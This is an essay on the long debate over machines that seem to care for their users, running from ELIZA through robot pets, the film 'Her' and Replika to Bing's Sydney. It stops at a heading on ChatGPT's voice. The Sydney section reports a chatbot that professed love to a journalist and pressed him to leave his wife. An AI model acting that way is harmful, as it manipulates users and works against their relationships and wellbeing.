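# The debate over machine affection from ELIZA to AI companions

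## ELIZA and Weizenbaum's case against machines that seem to care

Machine affection is behaviour by a machine that looks like caring about its user, whether or not the machine feels anything. People have grown attached to such machines since the mid-1960s, and others have argued for almost as long about whether anyone should build them. Those who raise the deception objection argue that these machines mislead people, and that this is wrong even when it comforts them. Defenders of the benefit view think machine affection is good if it leaves people better off, even if the machine feels nothing.

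The argument began with ELIZA, a conversational program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented in a journal article in January 1966. The program had only 411 lines of code, according to Software Heritage's exhibition text *ELIZA*.

### How the program produced its replies

The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, which typed its reply on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the replies by imagining a foreigner with a good ear and very little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". The foreigner can still sound sympathetic by asking "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", because "How long have you been" works with almost anything that follows "I am".

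ELIZA scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords listed in its dictionary, favoring those with a higher rank. It then tried the keyword's decomposition rules, which were patterns for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. When a pattern matched, ELIZA used a reassembly rule to build the reply from some of those parts and a stock phrase.

One of Weizenbaum's examples is "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA splits this into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me" using the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for the third part. The program drops the first part, puts "hate" in place of the 3 and types "What makes you think I hate you". It doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so the same rules would turn "It seems that you tickle me" into "What makes you think I tickle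 you".

If the user left off the final "me", that pattern would fail and the program would try others, ending with (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence containing "you". If it found no keyword at all, it typed an empty remark to keep the conversation going or went back to something the user had typed earlier. Going back to an earlier remark produced the most impressive line in the specimen conversation that Weizenbaum printed. The user, a woman whose boyfriend had made her come, typed only "Bullies", and the program replied with a question about whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend. The historian Grabiner (1986) explained in *Computers and the Nature of Man* that the program treated a topic as important if the user had put "my" in front of it. Every other reply in the specimen responds only to the sentence just before it, so readers supply any continuity they find among those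 replies.

The same conversation includes about the simplest form of machine affection. When the woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, the program replies that it is sorry to hear it. The reply is a stock phrase with her own word, "depressed," added at the end.

### Why a therapist

The keywords and rules made up a script, which was separate from the program and could be replaced by anyone. The script that made ELIZA famous was called DOCTOR. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) insist on the difference between the program and its scripts. They count at least five versions of ELIZA and several other scripts, including one for teaching mathematics. Their team found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021, and their book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026) tells its history.

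DOCTOR imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose technique encourages patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, so the programmer did not have to store any facts about boats.

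The patient's supposition matters more to the later debate than the rules do. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker makes this supposition, and that it helps the speaker keep feeling heard and understood. Speakers then protect that impression by crediting the other party with knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. All of this, he wrote, is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", and the impression may be false between two human beings as well. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a later interview in which he made the same argument, saying that people at cocktail parties keep up conversations they only half follow, and that "It's not cheating."

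Weizenbaum was less relaxed about building a machine on this principle. Shrager points to a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum had already described anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program as setting out to fool observers for a while. In a second paper on ELIZA, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) conceded that DOCTOR kept the conversation going by concealing its own misunderstandings. He wrote that people sometimes do this out of politeness, but nobody could reasonably make it a general strategy, and that the program's aim would have to change from hiding misunderstanding to exposing it. By then he had written a script that did so. Before computing the area of a ball, it asked the user to confirm that a ball was a sphere. This is an early form of the deception objection, stated as a design fault that a programmer could correct.

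### The secretary and the "young lady"

The best-known story about ELIZA also comes from the 1967 paper. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum told the story to show how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. By the time he retold it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he had come to find it alarming. He wrote that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR, and that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

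Later writers often take the secretary to be the woman in the printed conversation, whom Weizenbaum's book calls a "young lady". Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, for instance, has one woman type the famous lines and then ask Weizenbaum to leave. Berry and Ciston (2024) searched the archives for both women. An informant who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told them that the secretary was the original "young lady", but they found nothing substantive in the MIT records to settle the question and left it open. They accept that the secretary used ELIZA, and in August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of her name, but the only evidence for her request is Weizenbaum's own account. The conversation itself exists in several versions. In a typescript of 22 March 1965 the user types "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 article she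 types "It's true", and the parent is her mother. Hand-edited copies suggest that Weizenbaum tidied the text before publication, and he may have assembled it from more than one session. The printed conversation is therefore good evidence of the kind of reply ELIZA gave, but not of what any particular user felt.

Others later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling it does not have. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1995 of people reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who thought that users project their own complexity onto the program. People still confide in chatbots, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* cites an emotional conversation that OpenAI's head of safety had with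 ChatGPT.

It is less clear that the users of the 1960s were deluded. Weizenbaum wrote in a 1967 paper that he told people to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and on no account to leave the role. Someone who follows these instructions will type intimate things whatever she believes about the machine. The secretary's request is ambiguous too, because people who write in a diary also want privacy from their employer without thinking that the diary understands them.

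### Colby's proposal

Psychiatrists were the first to argue for the benefit view. Kenneth Colby of Stanford University had advised Weizenbaum on the list-handling software that Weizenbaum later used to write ELIZA. In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA article, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed a conversational program as a treatment. Colby and his colleagues argued that far more people needed psychotherapy than therapists could treat, and that a program could work cheaply and on a large scale. Many of its patients would otherwise get no treatment, so the program could do good without equaling a good therapist.

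Weizenbaum's own description of DOCTOR makes this case stronger. If the sense of being understood comes mostly from the speaker, a patient may get it from a machine. In his sketch of how a cure might come about, a therapist of the DOCTOR type only points out possible connections between things the patient has mentioned, hoping that the patient's beliefs will rearrange themselves accordingly. This process doesn't require the therapist to care about the patient. Many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed. In an interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum remembered them as "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for their use, while a group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious.

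In 1967 Weizenbaum raised no moral objection to Colby's plan. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field and that the technique might conceivably lead to something therapeutic. He expected unsolved technical problems to delay the plan for a very long time.

### *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Nine years later, Weizenbaum objected on principle. According to Grabiner, the psychiatrists' enthusiasm had shocked him because he took it as a sign of how many people now regarded human beings as complicated machines. Only someone who already thought of a therapist as a processor of information could suppose that such a program might do a therapist's work. In his book, he attacks that picture as false and, more importantly, as immoral, because it encourages people to treat one another as means and to look for technical solutions to human problems.

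In the book, Weizenbaum saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. But he claimed that a computer would learn about the world through a different history from any human being's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. He had used a similar premise in 1967 for nearly the opposite purpose. He argued then that since every life is unique, no person fully understands another, and it is unreasonable to demand more of a machine. He had also remarked in passing that any two people have some basis for understanding each other simply because they are human, and in 1976 this became his main point.

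From here he moved from what computers can do to what people ought to let them do. The computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some of human experience cannot be put into a language.
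- It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Buchanan had doubts about the first premise, noting that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous units, as in voting. He also thought a program is less dangerous when it can show its reasoning and the person in charge is able and willing to overrule it. That safeguard is sensible for a manager using a program to reach a decision, but it is harder to apply to a patient alone with DOCTOR, which worked by hiding how little it understood.

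### McCarthy's question and the lobotomy answer

The sharpest reply came from John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In a hostile review, he argued that computers should not do tasks that should not be done at all, but that psychotherapy was plainly not one of these. If a machine could cure people by psychotherapy, he could see no objection apart from the politics of the "new left", which he believed to be behind the book.

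Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, dismissed the political charge as irrelevant and then took up the question. He wrote that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, but he asked what harm it does to the patient and to the surgeon. A surgeon has to regard a patient as an object during the operation, he argued, and many surgeons end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He thought it worse still if patients come to see themselves that way. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image", and he could not call the result a cure in any full sense of the word. He also believed the practice would spread an idea of what it is to be human that would do far too much harm to human culture.

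The comparison does answer McCarthy's question as he put it. If a treatment can remove a disorder and still gravely harm the patient, the fact that it "cures" people cannot settle whether to use it. But the comparison does not show that therapy by computer causes such harm. Lobotomy had visibly damaged people who underwent it, while Weizenbaum pointed to no patient whom a program had left with a diminished idea of himself.

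Better machines would not refute Weizenbaum's objection of 1976. He had already granted that their intelligence might have no limit, and a program that relieved depression more reliably than any therapist would answer only his technical doubts of 1967. His argument is weakest in its prediction that patients would come to think of themselves as things. A researcher could test this by comparing how patients describe themselves after treatment by a program, after treatment by a therapist and after no treatment, but Weizenbaum gave no such measurements. With DOCTOR, he had seen people treat a machine as if it were a person. This may lead people to think of themselves as things, but his stories about ELIZA do not show that it does.

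The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, also at Stanford, came closest to saying so at the time. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he found one part of the book persuasive, the idea that compassion and judgement depend on a lifetime of being human. On therapy, he asked whether the users were really confused, or whether many of them found the exchange useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that it helped. Lederberg was sceptical of computer therapy himself, but he did not think that scepticism justified dismissing it. He argued that the patient does most of the work in any psychotherapy, and that a machine might assist as a book does.

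Weizenbaum seems never to have answered these questions in print. The passage on therapy is missing from the draft that Lederberg (1976) sent to McCarthy in March. Lederberg had revised the review by September, and Weizenbaum (1976) withdrew his reply to the original version as out of date but let his answer to McCarthy stand.

Experiments with ELIZA might have supplied some of the missing evidence. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built it mainly as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's words, and in his 1966 article Weizenbaum does ask what users who know they are talking to a machine come to believe about it. The MIT archives hold an outline of such experiments signed by Weizenbaum, but he never carried them out. They would have tested only part of what he feared, because the harm to human culture might keep growing even while each patient got better, and he did not say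 how anyone would detect that harm.

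## Tamagotchi and AIBO: whether comfort is enough

Thirty years after ELIZA, which needed nothing from its users, toy makers began to sell machines that needed looking after. The Tamagotchi, which Bandai released in Japan in 1996 and in the United States in 1997, was a small plastic egg with a screen that showed a creature said to come from another planet. Its owner had to feed it, clean it, amuse it and nurse it when it was sick. Each task took only the press of a button, but the demands came at unpredictable times. The creature grew from a child into a healthy adult if its owner cared for it well, and died if neglected. Children asked their parents to look after the eggs during school hours, so Tamagotchis were soon beeping in business meetings, as Turkle recalled in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007).

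Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999 for well over $1,000, was far more elaborate. It could walk, chase a ball and show six programmed "emotions" with its tail, eyes and movements, and its character depended on how its owner treated it. Donath (2018), in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, describes how its designers made it seem conscious. AIBO reacted to a loud noise at once but paused before responding to certain other things, as though thinking them over. The designers kept its body visibly mechanical so that people would expect little and be more impressed by its lifelike behavior. Sony had sold more than 150,000 AIBOs by 2006, according to *From AIBO to robosphere*. AIBO called for attention too, but its owners could switch it off when they went on vacation.

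### Turkle's change of mind

Turkle calls such a machine a relational artifact, an object that presents itself as having feelings and needs, so that people form a relationship with it. She argues that people become attached to a machine when it gets them to play parent, and she calls nurturance the "killer app" of bonding with computers. People who look after a creature and see it thrive also begin to want it to care about them in return.

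Turkle had once been much less worried. She was teaching courses with Weizenbaum at MIT when his *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976, and in *Diary* (Turkle, 2006) she remembered wanting to reassure him. She saw ELIZA as no more threatening than an interactive diary, because she thought its users knew they were pretending. They talked to the program "as if" it were a person to get things off their chests, and she believed the gap between program and person was too wide for anyone to miss.

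Turkle's fieldwork with the new machines, which she began in 1997, changed her mind. She found that "very little about these relationships seems to be experienced 'as if'". The machines understood people no better than ELIZA had. But some of them made eye contact, followed a person's movements and gestured in greeting, and she thinks evolution has prepared people to treat anything that does this as a partner. She calls these behaviors "Darwinian buttons". She also came to doubt her first reading of ELIZA, and thought the students might have been happy to talk to a machine without pretending it was a person.

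In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues tried to weaken children's attachment to a robot by showing them how it worked. They introduced 30 children, aged 5 to 13, to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms was broken, and the children tried to make it comfortable and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer, Brian Scassellati, then spent half an hour showing each child how the robot tracked eyes and copied movements, reducing it to a long list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were treating Cog as a playmate again and competing for its attention. Weizenbaum had proposed in 1967 that programs should expose their misunderstandings. The Cog study suggests that, at least with children, explaining a machine does little to weaken its appeal.

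Turkle also gave 30 elementary-school children Furbies to take home. A Furby is an owl-like robot toy that at first speaks only "Furbish" and gradually switches to English. Most of the children believed they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". One nine-year-old said hers was alive, but "a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive".

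Turkle does not report a comparison with ordinary toys in either study, and many children would refuse a replacement for a worn-out teddy bear. She answers that a child has to imagine what a teddy bear wants, while a robot doll cries or calls out "Hug me!" by itself. A study of 80 preschoolers, described by the University of Washington in 2002, partly supports her. The researchers gave each child both AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children cuddled the stuffed dog but also tossed it, squashed it and sat on it, while they tended to stroke AIBO gently, as they would a real dog. They more often made up a life for the stuffed dog and more often tried to get AIBO to respond. But when the researchers asked about the two toys, the children reasoned about them in similar ways.

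Turkle acknowledges that relational artifacts comfort people. In a Massachusetts nursing home, she watched Ruth, a 72-year-old whose son had broken off contact, comfort herself by comforting a robot seal called Paro. Ruth stroked it and told it that she knew it was sad. Turkle objects that Paro understood nothing, and that a relationship depends on what both parties feel. She asks whether such attachments might make people feel good but still be bad for them "as moral beings".

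Turkle fears that people will come to prefer company that makes no demands. One owner told an interviewer that AIBO was better than a real dog because it would never betray her or die suddenly. In *Robot Companions*, Turkle (2014) writes that people often begin by calling a robot companion better than nothing and end by calling it better than anything.

Turkle takes her hardest case from a former colleague, Richard, who was left severely disabled by a car accident. Some of his carers had hurt him on purpose, and one had dragged him by his tubes. He told Turkle a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the cruel carer, because that person "had a story" and he could find out about it. Richard knew how bad human care can be, which gives his preference some weight, but other patients may not share it. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in Turkle's nursing-home study, said he would rather tell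 his problems to a robot because it would not criticize him.

### Sparrow's deception objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the deception objection in detail in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He was answering proposals to give robot pets to lonely old people. Sony's promotional material at the time called AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

Sparrow begins with what people gain from real pets. A dog gives its owner something to talk about with strangers, and he grants that a robot could do that too. The more important benefits come from the relationship itself. The owner feels wanted because the animal depends on her and loved because it is glad to see her, and the two of them share experiences. From here he argues in four steps:

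1. To get these benefits from a robot, the owner must believe that it loves her back and that its frolicking when she comes home shows real happiness.
2. This belief is false. A robot experiences nothing and only imitates an animal that does.
3. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. The duty is weak, and some self-deception may even be good, but nobody should let a delusion draw them into spending time and energy on a worthless relationship.
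4. Anyone who makes or gives a robot pet while intending or foreseeing that its owner will fall into this delusion does the owner a wrong.

Sparrow puts most of the blame on those who make the robots or give them to others, and considers the owner more foolish than unethical. To show that a pleasant illusion is no real benefit, he imagines connecting grandparents in a drab nursing home to a virtual-reality machine that convinces them they are going to parties and skiing. He thinks few people would accept this as an answer to the grandparents' isolation, even if the grandparents agreed to it. The argument relies on an intuition that a defender of the benefit view may not share, especially if the grandparents would otherwise lie alone in the drab room.

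He also grants that the objection would no longer hold if someone built a robot with real feelings, and that it does not apply to people who enjoy a robot as a toy. Giving an AIBO to an aging relative who enjoys it that way is like giving them a television.

An obvious reply to this concession is that owners may enjoy a robot, and even grow fond of it, without believing anything false. Donath points out that people become attached to cars, kitchen knives and worn-in jeans. Sparrow anticipates this reply and accepts that owners consciously know their pet is a robot. But he concludes that an owner who truly loves it as she would love a dog, and not as she might love a car, must hold the false belief subconsciously. This makes his first step very hard to test, because an owner's sincere denial cannot count against it.

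An example from Donath gives him some support. People play fetch with a dog because the dog enjoys it, so it is hard to see why anyone would play fetch with a machine that enjoys nothing. Still, an owner who keeps throwing the ball for AIBO may be pretending or just like watching it run.

### What AIBO's owners wrote

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, studied 6,438 spontaneous postings in online AIBO forums. Of the participants, 75% wrote about AIBO as technology, 60% credited it with mental states and 59% described social rapport with it. Few gave it moral standing, for instance by writing that it deserved respect or had rights. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) puts the figure at 12% of members.

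These are percentages of people, although a later paper by one of the researchers gives the 12% as a share of postings. *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that the postings came from 182 adult owners, so 60% is about 109 people.

The overlap between these figures favors the reply to Sparrow. If 75% wrote about AIBO as technology and 60% wrote about its mental states, at least 35% did both. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) quotes one of these owners, who had bought his AIBO because the technology fascinated him and now considered it part of the family. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes another owner, Genie Boutchia, who turned down $850 for an AIBO named Lila. She said she knew the robots had no feelings but still felt guilty when she played with her two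 newer ones and left Lila out.

The low figure for moral standing also suggests that many of the owners who mentioned AIBO's moods were probably speaking loosely. If they had literally believed that it could suffer, they would presumably have added that it deserved good treatment. Even so, *Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad*, a comparison of 750 forum postings, found significantly more humanlike language about AIBO than about the vacuum cleaner or the tablet.

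But the 12% may be too low, because nobody had asked the forum members whether AIBO mattered morally. Owners of living dogs might not bother to write that their dogs have rights either. When a television program threw an AIBO into the garbage, one member called it "awful and mean" and another compared it to burying puppies in a bag. When researchers asked children directly, 76% gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. But two of the questions were whether it would be all right to throw AIBO away or to destroy it, and a child might say no just because the robot is expensive. Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) give the same warning about questions on harming robots in *What is a human?*.

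The forum study therefore shows that owners can be fond of a robot and still describe it correctly. It cannot show that none of them was deluded. Its participants were also enthusiasts who had sought out other owners online, while Sparrow was worried about lonely old people who are given a robot.

### Levy's argument and the nursing-home trial

David Levy, a chess master and writer on artificial intelligence, denied that a robot's affection has to be a sham. In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), he argued that nobody can observe another person's love directly, so people judge one another's feelings by what they say and do. If a robot behaves in every way as though it loves someone, that is reason enough to credit it with love. A person who believed in that love would not be mistaken, and Sparrow's objection would not apply. AIBO, with its six emotions, fell far short of this standard, so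 Levy's argument applies mainly to more capable machines.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, a 2020 article about a later version of this view, tests it on an imaginary robot dog that screams and runs away when someone kicks it. The robot behaves like a real dog, but a judgment about whether it feels pain should use all the relevant evidence, including how it came to behave that way. AIBO, for example, seemed to pause for thought because Sony's designers had added the pauses to create that impression. Nobody designed human beings to look loving, so Levy's comparison with other people is weaker than it first appears.

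The benefit view does not need Levy's conclusion. *Exploring behaviours perceived as important for human—Dog bonding*, a 2022 study of what makes owners bond with their dogs, argues that the user's perception of a robot dog matters, while the authenticity of its behavior may not. The benefit view then depends on whether robot pets help people, which Banks and colleagues (2008) tested in *Animal-Assisted Therapy and Loneliness in Nursing Homes*. They randomly assigned 38 residents to weekly half-hour visits with a living dog, the same visits with AIBO, or no visits. After about two months, loneliness had fallen in both visited groups compared with the residents who had no visits, and the researchers found no significant difference between the dog and the robot. Residents grew attached to both, but the strength of their attachment did not explain the fall in loneliness.

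This result challenges Sparrow's claim that contact with a robot pet would not increase the well-being of an isolated older person. He could answer that comfort from an illusion is not well-being, and no loneliness questionnaire can settle that. But if attachment does not explain the benefit, residents may not have needed to believe that AIBO loved them in order to feel less lonely.

With only about a dozen residents in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between dog and robot, so it does not show that the two are equally good. It also lasted only two months, so novelty could have affected the results. Because the comparison group had no visits, the residents who did may have benefited from having something to look forward to each week, which an entertaining toy might also have provided. *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, a later experiment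 with 11 Labradors and a 2018 AIBO, found that the dogs were better companions. For a resident who cannot have a dog, however, the relevant comparison is between robot visits and no visits.

Donath also makes an argument that does not depend on comfort, suggesting that compassion grows with practice, even if its object feels nothing. She imagines a child at a family gathering who ignores her grandmother to look after a Tamagotchi. One parent tells her to put the toy away and attend to real people, while another is glad that she is learning to be responsible. Turkle expects practice with undemanding machines to make people less compassionate toward one another. Neither offers a study that followed children long enough to show who is right.

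### Funerals for robot dogs

Sony stopped making AIBOs in 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Private repairers took over, including former Sony engineer Hiroshi Funabashi, who said his customers clearly thought of their robots as family members. Spare parts ran short, so the repairers had to take them from "deceased" AIBOs, but only after paying their respects. In 2015 the priest Bungen Oi held a funeral for 19 AIBOs at Kofuku-ji, a 450-year-old temple in Chiba Prefecture. Each robot lay on the altar with a tag giving its hometown and its family's name, and Oi prayed for its soul to leave its body. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*, a 2026 article, reports about 700 such services between 2015 and 2018, though this may be a count of robots, since one service could include many of them.

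Owners who held funerals for their robots did not necessarily think the robots had been alive. Donath compares the funerals to *kuyō*, Japanese rites of thanks for useful objects such as broken needles, old fans and eyeglasses, but notes that needles, unlike the robots, are not designed to seem conscious. Even Sparrow allows some grief for an object that carries family memories, such as a cheap watch.

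But the funerals are good evidence that the attachment lasted. Some owners had kept their AIBOs running for years after Sony abandoned the product, too long for novelty to explain their interest. *Carving Up Participation* quotes one owner, from a 2015 New York Times report, who explained the attachment the same way Turkle did: "It wasn't just a robot, because we had to raise it."

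## "Her", Replika, Sydney and ChatGPT's voice: machines that say they love the user

Sparrow had conceded that his deception objection would not apply to a robot with real feelings. Spike Jonze imagined such a machine in his film "Her" (2013). Theodore Twombly, a lonely man whose marriage has broken down, buys an operating system advertised as "a consciousness". The system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson, calls itself Samantha. They tell each other their most private thoughts and fall in love. The film gives no proof that Samantha feels anything, but it encourages the audience to think she does.

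### What Samantha's love is worth

Late in the film, Samantha admits she is talking to 8,316 other people at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. She insists that this makes her love Theodore more. He answers that she is either his or not his, and she soon leaves him for an existence he cannot share. Even if she means what she says, he is one of hundreds, knows almost nothing of her life and cannot make her stay. If a machine really felt love, that would answer Sparrow's objection, but it would not show that the love was good for the person who received it.

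The philosopher Jollimore (2015), in *This Endless Space between the Words*, doubts that Theodore could ever know whether Samantha feels anything. In response to Levy's argument that people should credit a robot with emotions if it behaves as though it has them, Jollimore imagines a doll with a tape player and a timer inside that make it cry when it is left alone for too long. Nobody would conclude that the doll suffers. Samantha is far more sophisticated, so he thinks people should treat her as though she might suffer, but should avoid romance with her. Like Turkle, he cares about authenticity. Theodore wants someone to actually care for him, and a skilled actor could make him feel cared for without doing so.

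Jollimore then assumes for the sake of argument that Samantha has emotions, but still finds the relationship lacking. In romantic love, he argues, each partner's happiness depends heavily on how the other is doing. Whether Theodore has a good or bad day can hardly matter much to someone with 641 other lovers. Samantha might reply that she gives him as much attention as any human partner could and has more to spare. But Jollimore thinks lovers care about their share of a partner's attention at least as much as the amount.

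In *Love in the Time of AI*, Kind reads the film more favorably. She thinks Theodore can reasonably take Samantha to be conscious because her responses are so varied and apt, and nobody can be certain about other people's minds either. She blames the trouble on Samantha's secrecy. Samantha knew Theodore believed they were exclusive and did not correct him. A human lover could do the same, and nothing in principle stops a machine from loving only one person.

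Kind's reply is persuasive about Samantha but applies less well to machines that feel nothing, because she concludes that a machine's suitability as an object of love depends partly on whether it could, at least in principle, feel affection. Exclusivity is also hard to reconcile with a product sold to millions. *Can you really fall in love with an AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports on a study of 17 people in relationships with chatbots, several of whom were jealous of other people's conversations with the same AI.

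In *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*, published by Religion Unplugged, the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu draws a harsher conclusion from the scene. She argues that when a busy person makes time for someone, the gesture has meaning because they could have spent that time elsewhere. A machine gives up nothing by paying attention, so its attention means nothing. This explains why constant availability is poor evidence of love. But the attention can still help the person who gets it, just as advice can help even if it took the adviser no effort.

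### Replika and the update of February 2023

Looking back at the film, The Ringer (2023) noted that real attempts to build such a companion have sometimes started from an existing person. Replika started from Roman Mazurenko, who was killed by a car in Moscow in November 2015. His close friend Eugenia Kuyda, a software entrepreneur whose company, Luka, was already developing chatbots, used his old text messages to make one that answered in his style. She noticed that people used it to tell Mazurenko things they had never told him. They seemed to want a listener more than they wanted to hear from him.

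Luka released Replika to the public in 2017 as an artificial friend that anyone could confide in without fear of judgment. Kuyda's reasoning resembles Weizenbaum's account of DOCTOR, in which the speaker supplies most of the sense of being understood. But Replika also expressed affection for its users. It told them that it missed them, and paying subscribers could make it a romantic partner and engage in erotic role-play with it. Weizenbaum never advertised ELIZA as caring about its users, but Replika's motto, as quoted by Religion Unplugged, begins "The AI companion who cares".

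On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It objected that Replika endangered children and emotionally fragile people and had no real way of checking a user's age. Within days, users in other countries found that their companions deflected erotic messages or changed the subject. The order had not required this, though the timing suggests it contributed. Some adult subscribers took the change as a romantic rejection, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services.

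Kuyda partly reversed the change in late March by letting only people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version. She wrote that the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Italy fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025, and the app was still banned there in September 2026, according to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

Boles also describes the largest study of the reaction. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. For ChatGPT they chose the August 2025 update, when OpenAI replaced a warm model with one that many users found colder. They classified each post by its tone and main emotion, and looked for explicit mentions of loss or mental health.

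| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Share of posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Many users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", which supports reading their reaction as grief. The rise in negative posts alone does not, because people also complain when a company removes a feature they have paid for. The percentages also measure posts rather than users, so a few distressed people who posted often could have raised them. De Freitas warned that Reddit users are not typical and that words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis. The study is strong evidence that the updates upset these communities, but it provides little evidence of how many users they harmed.

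People can grieve for a chatbot without believing it is a person. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from dozens of its users. She told Scientific American that they expressed deep grief but understood that the chatbot was not a person. They felt that their feelings about the connection were real, even if the connection itself might not be. This counts against Sparrow's suggestion that anyone who truly loves a robot must be deluded about it at some level.

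The updates gave critics an objection that did not depend on deception. After Sony stopped repairing AIBOs, working ones still behaved as they always had, but Luka could change every Replika overnight because the companions ran on the company's computers. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this vulnerability among the possible harms of such products. De Freitas accepts that attachment to an AI can make people more secure and resilient, but sees the danger in what the company may do next. Defenders of the benefit view can accept this objection too, since a companion that comforts someone for a year and then disappears may leave that person worse off.

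Users often blame the company rather than the companion. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post summarizing an MIT Media Lab paper, many think of the companion as separate from the model or company behind it. They can then believe that it still exists but that the company has trapped or censored it. The post adds that people who think the loss is reversible may get stuck trying to bring the old personality back.

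### Sydney

In the same month as the Replika update, another chatbot declared its love to a man who did not want it. Microsoft had opened a new version of its Bing search engine to testers on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot code-named Sydney internally. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, talked to it for about two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day and published the transcript two days later.

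Roose had steered the conversation away from ordinary searches. He asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide, and it listed destructive things it might like to do. Later it told him, as a secret, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, the chatbot insisted that he and his wife did not love each other, that they had just had a boring Valentine's dinner, and that he should leave her. He asked for help buying a rake, and it gave him some advice and then went back to declaring its love.

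ELIZA's users had read feeling into little more than questions and stock phrases, whereas Sydney declared its love outright and Roose kept refusing it. He knew that the chatbot was not conscious, and suggested that it might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human being, but he was still disturbed enough to have trouble sleeping. So neither the ELIZA effect nor Sparrow's version of the deception objection explains what went wrong. Roose worried that such programs would learn to push people into harmful acts. In his transcript, the chatbot tries to turn him against his wife and fails, but one conversation cannot show how often such attempts would succeed.

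Microsoft treated the behavior as a fault. It had already written that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead it to adopt a tone its designers had not intended. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such discoveries were part of the learning process. On 17 February the company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, though it began to relax the limits within a week. Reporters soon found that the chatbot ended conversations when they asked about its feelings.

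The limits may have worked because they kept conversations too short to drift. But some users had enjoyed Sydney and complained that Microsoft had lobotomized it, even though the company had built it for web search and they had known it for less than two weeks.

### ChatGPT's voice

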